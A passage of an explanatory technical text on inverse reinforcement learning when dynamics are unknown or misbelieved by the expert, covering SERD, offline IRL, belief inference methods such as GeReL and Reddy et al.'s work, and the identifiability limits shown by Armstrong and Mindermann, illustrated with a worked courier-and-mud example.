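In 100 trips, the courier takes the long path 88 times and the short path 12 times, slipping on 2 of the short trips. Suppose the learner currently estimates a slip probability of 0.1 and a penalty of 20 for each slip. It then predicts that the courier will take each path half the time. Each long trip adds 10 to the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the slip probability, and each short trip subtracts 10, for a total of 760. The recorded slips add only 2/0.1 − 10/0.9, or about 9. Most of the evidence that slips are more common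 than the learner estimates therefore comes from the courier's choices.

However, the choices are just as consistent with a higher cost per slip, because they depend only on the product of the slip probability and the cost. Once that product reaches 4, the choices provide no further information, and the 2 slips in 12 trips determine the slip probability. The best fit is a slip probability of 0.17 and a cost of 24, the same values that counting gives, so fitting both together gains nothing on a single field.

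The learner can estimate the dynamics more precisely when the same reward has to explain choices in different places. Suppose it also sees 100 trips across a second field, where the slip probability is 0.1 and the courier takes each path half the time. The learner can infer from the choices that the slip probability there is about half that on the first field. The 50 short trips on the second field are then also evidence about the first, and the standard error of the estimated slip probability on the first field falls from about 0.115 to 0.07.

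The learner can also draw conclusions about a path that nobody takes. If the courier never uses the short path on a third field in 100 trips, the slip probability there can't be estimated by counting. But a learner that has inferred a cost of about 20 per slip can conclude that this probability is probably above 0.27.

If the learner knew the exact penalty for a slip, the courier's choices on the first field would be more than 50 times as informative about the slip probability as the recorded slips. Herman and colleagues credit Golub, Chase and Yu with showing in 2013 that knowing the reward makes estimates of the dynamics more accurate. But a flexible reward makes the choices less informative. If the household robot has a feature for distance to the wall, a slow carpet and a liking for walls could each cause the same detour, and SERD cannot tell them apart.

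#### The satellite-image experiment

Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a grid laid over a satellite image, where an agent could move in four directions or stay put. In open terrain, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise took the agent to the left or right of the intended direction. In forest, a move succeeded with probability 0.3 and otherwise took the agent to another neighbouring cell or left it in place, so the agent had to choose between shortcuts through the forest and longer, more reliable routes. The reward had two features, image brightness (which favoured roads) and a goal marker, each with a weight of 6.

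The learner was given the locations of the forest cells. It estimated one set of outcome probabilities for each direction in each type of terrain and another for staying put. With five outcomes in each of the nine sets, it had 45 transition parameters but only two reward weights. Because those two weights had to explain every choice on the map, the learner could infer a lot about the dynamics from the choices.

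SERD's models gave new demonstrations a higher likelihood than those of causal entropy IRL and relative entropy IRL, which both relied on dynamics estimated by counting transitions. The difference was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations. SERD's transition probabilities and policy were also closer to the true ones. Relative entropy IRL did worst, probably because it handles random outcomes badly. It also lost its main advantage, which is that it can use trajectories sampled from the real environment. No such samples could be collected, so its trajectories came from the estimated dynamics.

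Next, the researchers moved the learned rewards and dynamics to a different satellite image. SERD again predicted the expert best, significantly so with more than 12 demonstrations. This shows that its reward and dynamics work well together in a new place, but not that the reward is accurate by itself, because each learner planned with its own estimated dynamics. To test the reward alone, the researchers would have had to combine it with the true dynamics, as Boularias and colleagues did.

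The simulated expert also knew the true dynamics and chose its actions exactly as the learner assumed. In a later thesis, Herman applied the approach to demonstrations in which people steered a simulated robot through a crowded hallway, and it also predicted their behaviour more accurately.

### How quickly the reward improves with more data

At temperature 1, the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert have the form log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ ν(s′) ], with ν free. Suppose the learner knows the expert's policy but calculates the average with estimated dynamics. Using the true dynamics instead would change each reward by at most

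γ × (largest value of |ν|) × Δ

where Δ is again the largest difference between the two transition functions. So every reward the learner might infer has a neighbour that fits the true dynamics. With n samples of each action in each state, Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and four times as much data halves the distance to that neighbour.

This result is weaker than it may seem, because the neighbour is only one of many rewards that fit and may not be the expert's own. The distance also depends on the size of ν. The earlier learner assumes a slip probability of 0.21 when the true one is 0.2, and gives a dry trip along the short path a reward of a and a slip a reward of b. If a and b must both lie between −20 and 20, each possible answer is within about 0.3 of one that fits at the true probability. For the extreme answer of a = 206 and b = −794, the distance is 10. Both figures are consistent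 with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which rules out any useful guarantee when the reward is unrestricted.

If the expert is optimal, the learner may not need the exact probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli show that estimating the average they take over the feasible set requires only finding out which states the expert visits and what it does there. The rarest of those states are then the hardest to find. Mud appears in 2.4% of the courier's trips, so the learner needs about 125 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

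Guarantees about the expert's own reward require stronger assumptions and tend to improve more slowly with more data. Hong and colleagues' limit on the error in the reward parameters is proportional to the square root of Δ, so it shrinks only with the fourth root of n, and halving it takes 16 times as many samples. In the courier example, if the step weight is known, the error in D shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/√n, once the estimated slip probability is roughly right. But n counts attempts at the short path, and only 12% of the courier's trips include one.

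### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

In medicine or driving, letting a learner experiment may be too dangerous, so it has to learn from existing recordings. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a method that Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2023 for this "offline" setting. The learner first fits a model of the dynamics to the recorded transitions. It then alternates between solving for the soft-optimal policy in this model and adjusting the reward to make the expert's actions more probable. A penalty lowers the value of actions that the recordings cover poorly, so that the policy doesn't exploit the model's errors.

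Zeng and colleagues' guarantee has the form

squared error in the reward ≤ O(1/√N) + error in the dynamics model

where N is the amount of data. As with Hong and colleagues' limit, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data, even if the model is perfect. If the model can't represent the true dynamics, its error remains however large N becomes. The guarantee also assumes that the dynamics have a linear structure, and the lecture note warns that it doesn't extend directly to neural networks. The note sees the method as essentially a neural version of an older technique from economics, due to Hotz and Miller, with much the same strengths and weaknesses. It treats the penalty as a separate ingredient that one could add to any of the methods it covers.

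Whether the penalty helps depends on where the learner applies it. Including it in the model used to predict the expert can distort the inferred reward, because the expert knows the dynamics and has no reason to avoid a path just because the recordings rarely show it. Suppose the courier's learner has the correct slip probability but adds a penalty of 2 to the short path for lack of data. The penalty then accounts for half of the courier's aversion to the path, so the learner infers a reward of −10 per slip instead of −20. On a well-recorded field where the dry path is three steps longer, the penalty disappears, and the learner would choose the mud and lose 1 unit per trip. A learner can avoid this error and stay cautious about unfamiliar paths by inferring the reward without the penalty and adding it only when planning its own route.

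## When the expert is wrong about the dynamics

Most of the methods so far assume that the expert knows how the world works. Suppose instead that a new drain has dried out much of the courier's field. The slip probability on the short path is now 0.05, but the courier still believes it is 0.2, so it goes on taking the long path on 88% of trips. A learner that has measured the field perfectly reasons that

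0.05 × D = 4

and infers a cost of 80 per slip, four times the true cost. A learner with an out-of-date map that still gave the probability as 0.2 would infer the correct cost of 20.

The courier makes choices using a believed transition function that differs from the one that produces the outcomes. IRL infers rewards from those choices, so it needs the transition function the courier believes in. Recording more outcomes doesn't help, because it only makes the learner more certain of the true probability, 0.05.

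The learner needs the real transition function when it later plans its own route. If it infers D = 20 from the courier's belief and then plans with the real slip probability, it takes the short path and has an average penalty of 1. The courier's average is 1.88. A learner with D = 80 takes the long path and has a penalty of 2.

Steinhardt and Evans give everyday examples of the same mistake. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. If someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work, they may believe it works, they may have picked up the wrong pill, or they may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. Conversely, if a person knows more than the learner assumes, a sensible plan can look irrational.

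Shaheen, West and Zhang found in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026) that people's beliefs about danger change the feedback they give. They asked 211 people to help plan an elf's route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. They randomly assigned each person to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal stayed the same, and nobody saw the elf slip or succeed. People who read that the ground was slippery rated slips as more likely and favoured routes suited to slippery ground. This happened whether they compared two routes, corrected one or placed obstacles to make the elf replan. A learner that assumed everyone had the same beliefs would have inferred that the two groups wanted different things.

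The measured change in belief accounted for just over half of the instructions' effect on feedback when the ground looked like dry grass, and about a third when it looked icy. The rest could be because people were simply complying with the instructions, or because the measure of belief was crude, a single rating from 1 to 5. Shaheen and colleagues point out that people may never correct a false belief, because a cautious person can stop a robot from trying the action that would disprove it.

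### The same choices fit many beliefs

If the learner doesn't know what dynamics the expert believes in, it has to infer them as well as the reward. Herman and colleagues listed the believed and the real dynamics as separate unknowns when they introduced SERD, although their experiments treated the two as the same. Separating them makes the problem much harder because different combinations of belief and reward can produce the same behavior. For example, a courier that believes it slips with probability 0.2 and assigns each slip a penalty of 20 behaves exactly like one that believes the probability is 0.05 and assigns each slip a penalty of 80.

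Even the sign of the reward is uncertain. Compare a courier that hates mud and expects it on the short path with one that loves mud and expects it on the long path. For each, the value of the long path minus the value of the short one is

hates mud: −2 − (0.2 × −20) = 2

loves mud: (−2 + 0.2 × 20) − 0 = 2

Both couriers take the long path 88% of the time.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a more general version of this problem. It models a person as a reward function and a "planner", which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even if the learner knows the policy and the environment perfectly, every reward function is compatible with the policy, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always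 outputs the observed policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, if complexity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to compute the policy. A few more lines of code can then turn the policy into an absurd explanation, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, or wants precisely the action they take at each moment. These absurd explanations are therefore almost as short as the shortest possible. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so a reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

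The proof leaves some room for doubt, because "about equally" means up to a constant that depends on the programming language. Also, Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a reasonable account of a human being is much longer than the absurd ones. They support this with evidence that human judgements of rationality are complicated and inconsistent.

A false belief is also a much narrower kind of irrationality than an arbitrary planner allows. If the learner assumes that the courier makes Boltzmann choices under some belief, it can rule out a courier that wants nothing, because that courier would take each path half the time whatever it believed. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) similarly argues that the impossibility result applies only when the decision process is unknown. The paper concedes that the reward remains ambiguous, and the mud-loving courier is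 a severe example of this.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) is right that the learner needs information beyond the expert's choices. This can come from knowing the reward in some tasks, from assumptions about what the expert believes the dynamics are, or from situations in which those beliefs are obvious. But the paper is too optimistic in saying that someone who knows a person's behaviour and how rational they are can deduce their preferences, since many rewards fit even an expert whose decision process the learner understands completely.

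### Tasks with a known reward

Suppose someone hires the courier to cross the drained field and fines it 20 for each slip, and the courier cares only about these fines and the usual penalty of 1 per step. It takes the long path on 88% of trips, so the learner can infer that the courier believes the slip probability is 4/20, or 0.2. Later the courier carries a parcel of unknown fragility and takes the long path on 98% of trips. The long path must now be worth 4 more than the short one, which makes the expected slip penalty on the short path 6 and the penalty for each slip 30. A learner that used the real probability of 0.05 would have inferred a penalty of 120 per slip.

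*Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013) used known goals in this way to study a subject controlling a brain-machine interface, a device that turns neural activity into movement. Because sensory feedback arrives late, the subject has to predict the device's current state from an internal model. Golub and colleagues found that this internal model differed from the device's true dynamics and explained the recorded neural signals significantly better than those dynamics did. A later study of rhesus monkeys, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015), attributed roughly 65% of movement errors to the mismatch, so a learner that treated those errors as random noise would have missed a systematic cause.

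Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, extended the idea to more general dynamics and rewards. Their method looks for a single believed transition function T that explains a person's actions across several tasks with known rewards Rᵢ. For each task it also fits a table or neural network Qᵢ, which gives the value that the person assigns to each action. It minimises

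−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

where

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′) ]

The first term makes the observed actions probable under a soft-optimal policy based on Qᵢ. The second, weighted by ρ, penalises any difference between Qᵢ and the values someone would calculate if they believed T. The method never compares T with what happened after each action, because the person may have expected something else.

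Even when the reward is known, one task isn't enough to identify what a person believes about the dynamics. If they are trying to reach a single target, everything they do fits the belief that each action will take them straight there. With several targets, one set of beliefs has to explain the movements towards all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the believed outcomes of an action to those that some action could really produce. This suits a person who has mixed up the buttons, and it helped when the simulated person had mixed them up in the same way everywhere.

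In one simulation, the person had to move an object to a target and believed the arrow keys set its velocity, when they actually set its acceleration. The method recovered this belief. In another, the person moved around a grid of 49 cells with scrambled direction buttons. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the person's reward when it used the real dynamics, but learned it accurately when it used the belief the method had estimated from other tasks. A variant of SERD that inferred the reward and the belief together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach. Reddy and colleagues note that their method could in principle also learn from tasks with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the belief too hard to identify.

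They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, with nine landing sites as separate tasks. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the model of the game that best explained their actions ran slower than the real game. To test this model, they had a computer use it to work out where a player expected each action to take the craft, then choose the action that would really take it there. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

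These results show that the estimated model is useful, but not that it describes what the players believed. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make the game easier for anyone. A player who understood the physics but reacted slowly could look much like one who thought the game was slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler model because the full one demands too much thought. The experiment with people didn't infer rewards, so the evidence that the method corrects a learned reward comes from simulation.

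### Inferring beliefs and rewards from ratings

Gong and Zhang study the harder problem in which the learner knows neither the reward nor the belief. A person watches a robot and rates its behaviour. The person may misjudge what the robot can do, so they could give a low rating because they dislike the result or because they expected a different action to work better.

Their method, GeReL, assumes that the person imagines a good policy for the robot, based on their own reward and their belief about the robot's dynamics. The predicted rating of a recorded trajectory with n steps is

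rating = highest rating × ( π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ) )^(1/n)

where π is the imagined policy. A robot that does what the person would have had it do gets a high rating. GeReL starts with a prior over the reward weights and another over the outcomes of each action, then searches for the combination of simple distributions that best approximates the posterior over both.

Gong and Zhang tested it with simulated ratings on a 7-by-7 grid that had a rewarding corner and a corner to avoid. The simulated person either had up and down reversed or had all four directions mixed up.

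| Method | Reward error, up and down reversed | Belief error | Reward error, all directions mixed up | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.2 | 0.06 | 12.6 | 0.08 |
| SERD, adapted to ratings | 16.4 | 0.38 | 17.6 | 0.57 |
| GeReL with the true dynamics | 26.7 | 0.56 | 24.0 | 0.91 |
| Maximum entropy IRL with the true dynamics | 23.3 | 0.56 | 28.0 | 0.91 |

When the expert believed up and down were reversed, the two methods that assumed the expert's belief was correct converged on roughly the opposite of the true reward. GeReL found the right pattern, but its reward error was still about half theirs.

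GeReL's success here is surprising, because a person who wants to reach the top of the grid but confuses the up and down buttons favours much the same buttons as a person who wants to reach the bottom and doesn't confuse them. The two differ mainly in how strongly they prefer one button to another in each cell. GeReL's success therefore probably depends on its priors and on the simulated person giving ratings exactly as its model assumes. Gong and Zhang accept that the solution isn't unique and that their choice of distributions introduces a bias.

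They also ran a study with people, in which a robot fetched coffee and could use an umbrella in the rain at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, with 12 usable responses in each. Before watching the robots, the humanoid group thought a spill more likely (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale) and cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). In the simulator, the humanoid was less likely to spill. From the ratings that followed, GeReL inferred that the humanoid group cared more about the robot getting wet, which matched their earlier answers. The version that assumed correct beliefs inferred the opposite, presumably because it interpreted worry about spills as indifference to rain. The study illustrates the problem well, but with so few people, and p-values of 0.047 and 0.027 for the differences between the groups, it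 is weak evidence for how reliably GeReL solves it.

### Assuming that the expert is nearly right

Another way to break the tie is to assume that the expert's belief is probably close to the truth. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a prior with an adjustable strength λ. Their learner chooses the reward and the believed transition function T that maximise the average over the recordings of

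log π(a | s) + λ log T(s′ | s, a)

When λ is 1, this is SERD's objective for an expert who knows the dynamics. A smaller λ lets the belief differ more from the recorded outcomes, and when λ is 0, the objective doesn't depend on them.

On the drained field, every λ above zero gives the same wrong answer, D = 80. The learner can explain the choices equally well with the believed probability set to the recorded 0.05, so the prior selects that value. This breaks the tie, but it does so by assuming that the courier wasn't mistaken about the probability.

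The strength of the prior matters once there is a second field. Suppose the slip probability there is 0.1, which the courier judges correctly, so it takes each path half the time. The learner sees equal numbers of trips across both fields, with slips at their true rates. If λ is very small, the learner infers believed probabilities of about 0.15 and 0.07 and a cost of 27 per slip. These estimates explain the choices on both fields, and the inferred cost is fairly close to the true cost of 20. If λ is very large, the learner keeps the believed probabilities at the true values of 0.05 and 0.1 and infers a cost of about 31. It then predicts that the courier takes the long path on 39% of trips across the first field and 75% across the second, but the true figures are 88% and 50%.

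Wei and colleagues are mainly interested in large values of λ, because they make the learner's policy robust. The reason appears when they rewrite the discounted version of the first term. If the believed dynamics are accurate wherever the expert goes, it is approximately

(reward the expert collected in the recordings) − (value of the learner's best policy under T)

The learner adjusts both the reward and T to make this difference as large as possible. It can do so by making T less favourable to its own policy, but the prior prevents this wherever there are recordings. T therefore becomes pessimistic only where there are none, and a policy trained under it stays near the recorded places. This makes sense because an expert who knows the dynamics and never goes somewhere probably has a good reason. The learner thus becomes cautious without the hand-designed penalty that other offline methods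 use. But if the expert avoids a place because of a mistaken fear, the learner learns to avoid it too.

The first test of the method used a 5-by-5 grid, where the expert headed for the top right corner. With λ at 0.001, the learner inferred that the expert believed in impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. It also spread the reward too widely, putting only 21% of the total weight on the goal instead of the true 100%. With λ at 0.5 and 10, impossible moves were rarer and the goal's share rose to 43% and 41%, respectively. A learner that estimated the dynamics first and then held them fixed put 36% on the goal, but also assigned high rewards to cells far from it.

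Wei and colleagues compared two versions of their method with earlier offline methods on three simulated walking and running robots. For each robot, they used ten expert trajectories and three sets of other recordings. Their versions did best in six of the nine comparisons and were close to the best in two more. In the ninth, they clearly lost to the penalty-based method that Zeng and colleagues had proposed. The recordings in that comparison covered little of what the expert did, which probably made the learner too pessimistic. The version that follows the full objective usually scored higher than the simplified one for large λ, but its training was less stable.

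The experts in these tests weren't mistaken about the dynamics, so the prior was correct. The tests support using the method to learn from limited recordings, but they don't show how well it handles an expert who is wrong about the dynamics. Wei and colleagues suggest priors for biased human demonstrators as future work.

### Watching the expert in several environments

When the courier's beliefs were correct, observing it under different slip probabilities helped separate the weights on steps and mud. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a stronger 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. If the learner can see the optimal policy under every possible transition function, the only remaining ambiguity is harmless, such as multiplying every reward by a positive number.

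That result holds only if the expert knows each new environment. If the courier thinks every path is four times as slippery as it is, a learner that uses the true probabilities infers D = 80 on every field, so adding more fields with the same exaggeration won't reveal the error. If the exaggeration varies between fields, no single D fits, but the poor fit doesn't show that the courier's belief is the cause.

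A better choice is an environment in which the expert's belief is obvious. Suppose the short path on a third field crosses a visible ditch of the same mud, so the courier knows that taking it means getting muddy. The dry path there is 20 steps longer, and the courier takes each path half the time. The learner can conclude that getting muddy is as bad for the courier as 20 extra steps, then return to the original field and work out that the courier believes the slip probability is 0.2. This reverses the approach of Reddy and colleagues, who use a known reward to find the belief. The method assumes that the courier's attitude to mud is the same on both fields.

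*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn the whole planner from behaviour in many gridworlds. The planner is a neural network that starts approximately rational and then adapts to the demonstrator. One test keeps the rewards the same but moves the walls, to see whether the learned planner and reward still predict what the demonstrator does. According to Hong and colleagues, the paper concludes that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge.

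Some of that difficulty arises because many human mistakes aren't false beliefs about dynamics. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting their passwords, and a learner might infer that this person wants to reset them. They also simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last one. If the learner models her as rational apart from random noise, then after six days it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. If its model also allows for her overvaluing the present, that probability never gets so high. A learner that can model only false beliefs as mistakes will have to explain Alice's delay by attributing one to her, perhaps that the work gets easier with time.

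Steinhardt and Evans's hardest case is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many situations, so standard IRL would accept it even with unlimited data. People who know about addiction may reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions behind such judgements "normative", because they concern what should count as a reasonable choice and can't be learned from observed behaviour alone. Steinhardt and Evans discuss one such assumption, that people's choices reflect their values better after they have thought carefully, taken advice or tried the options. A learner could then give those choices more weight, but someone has to decide which ones qualify.
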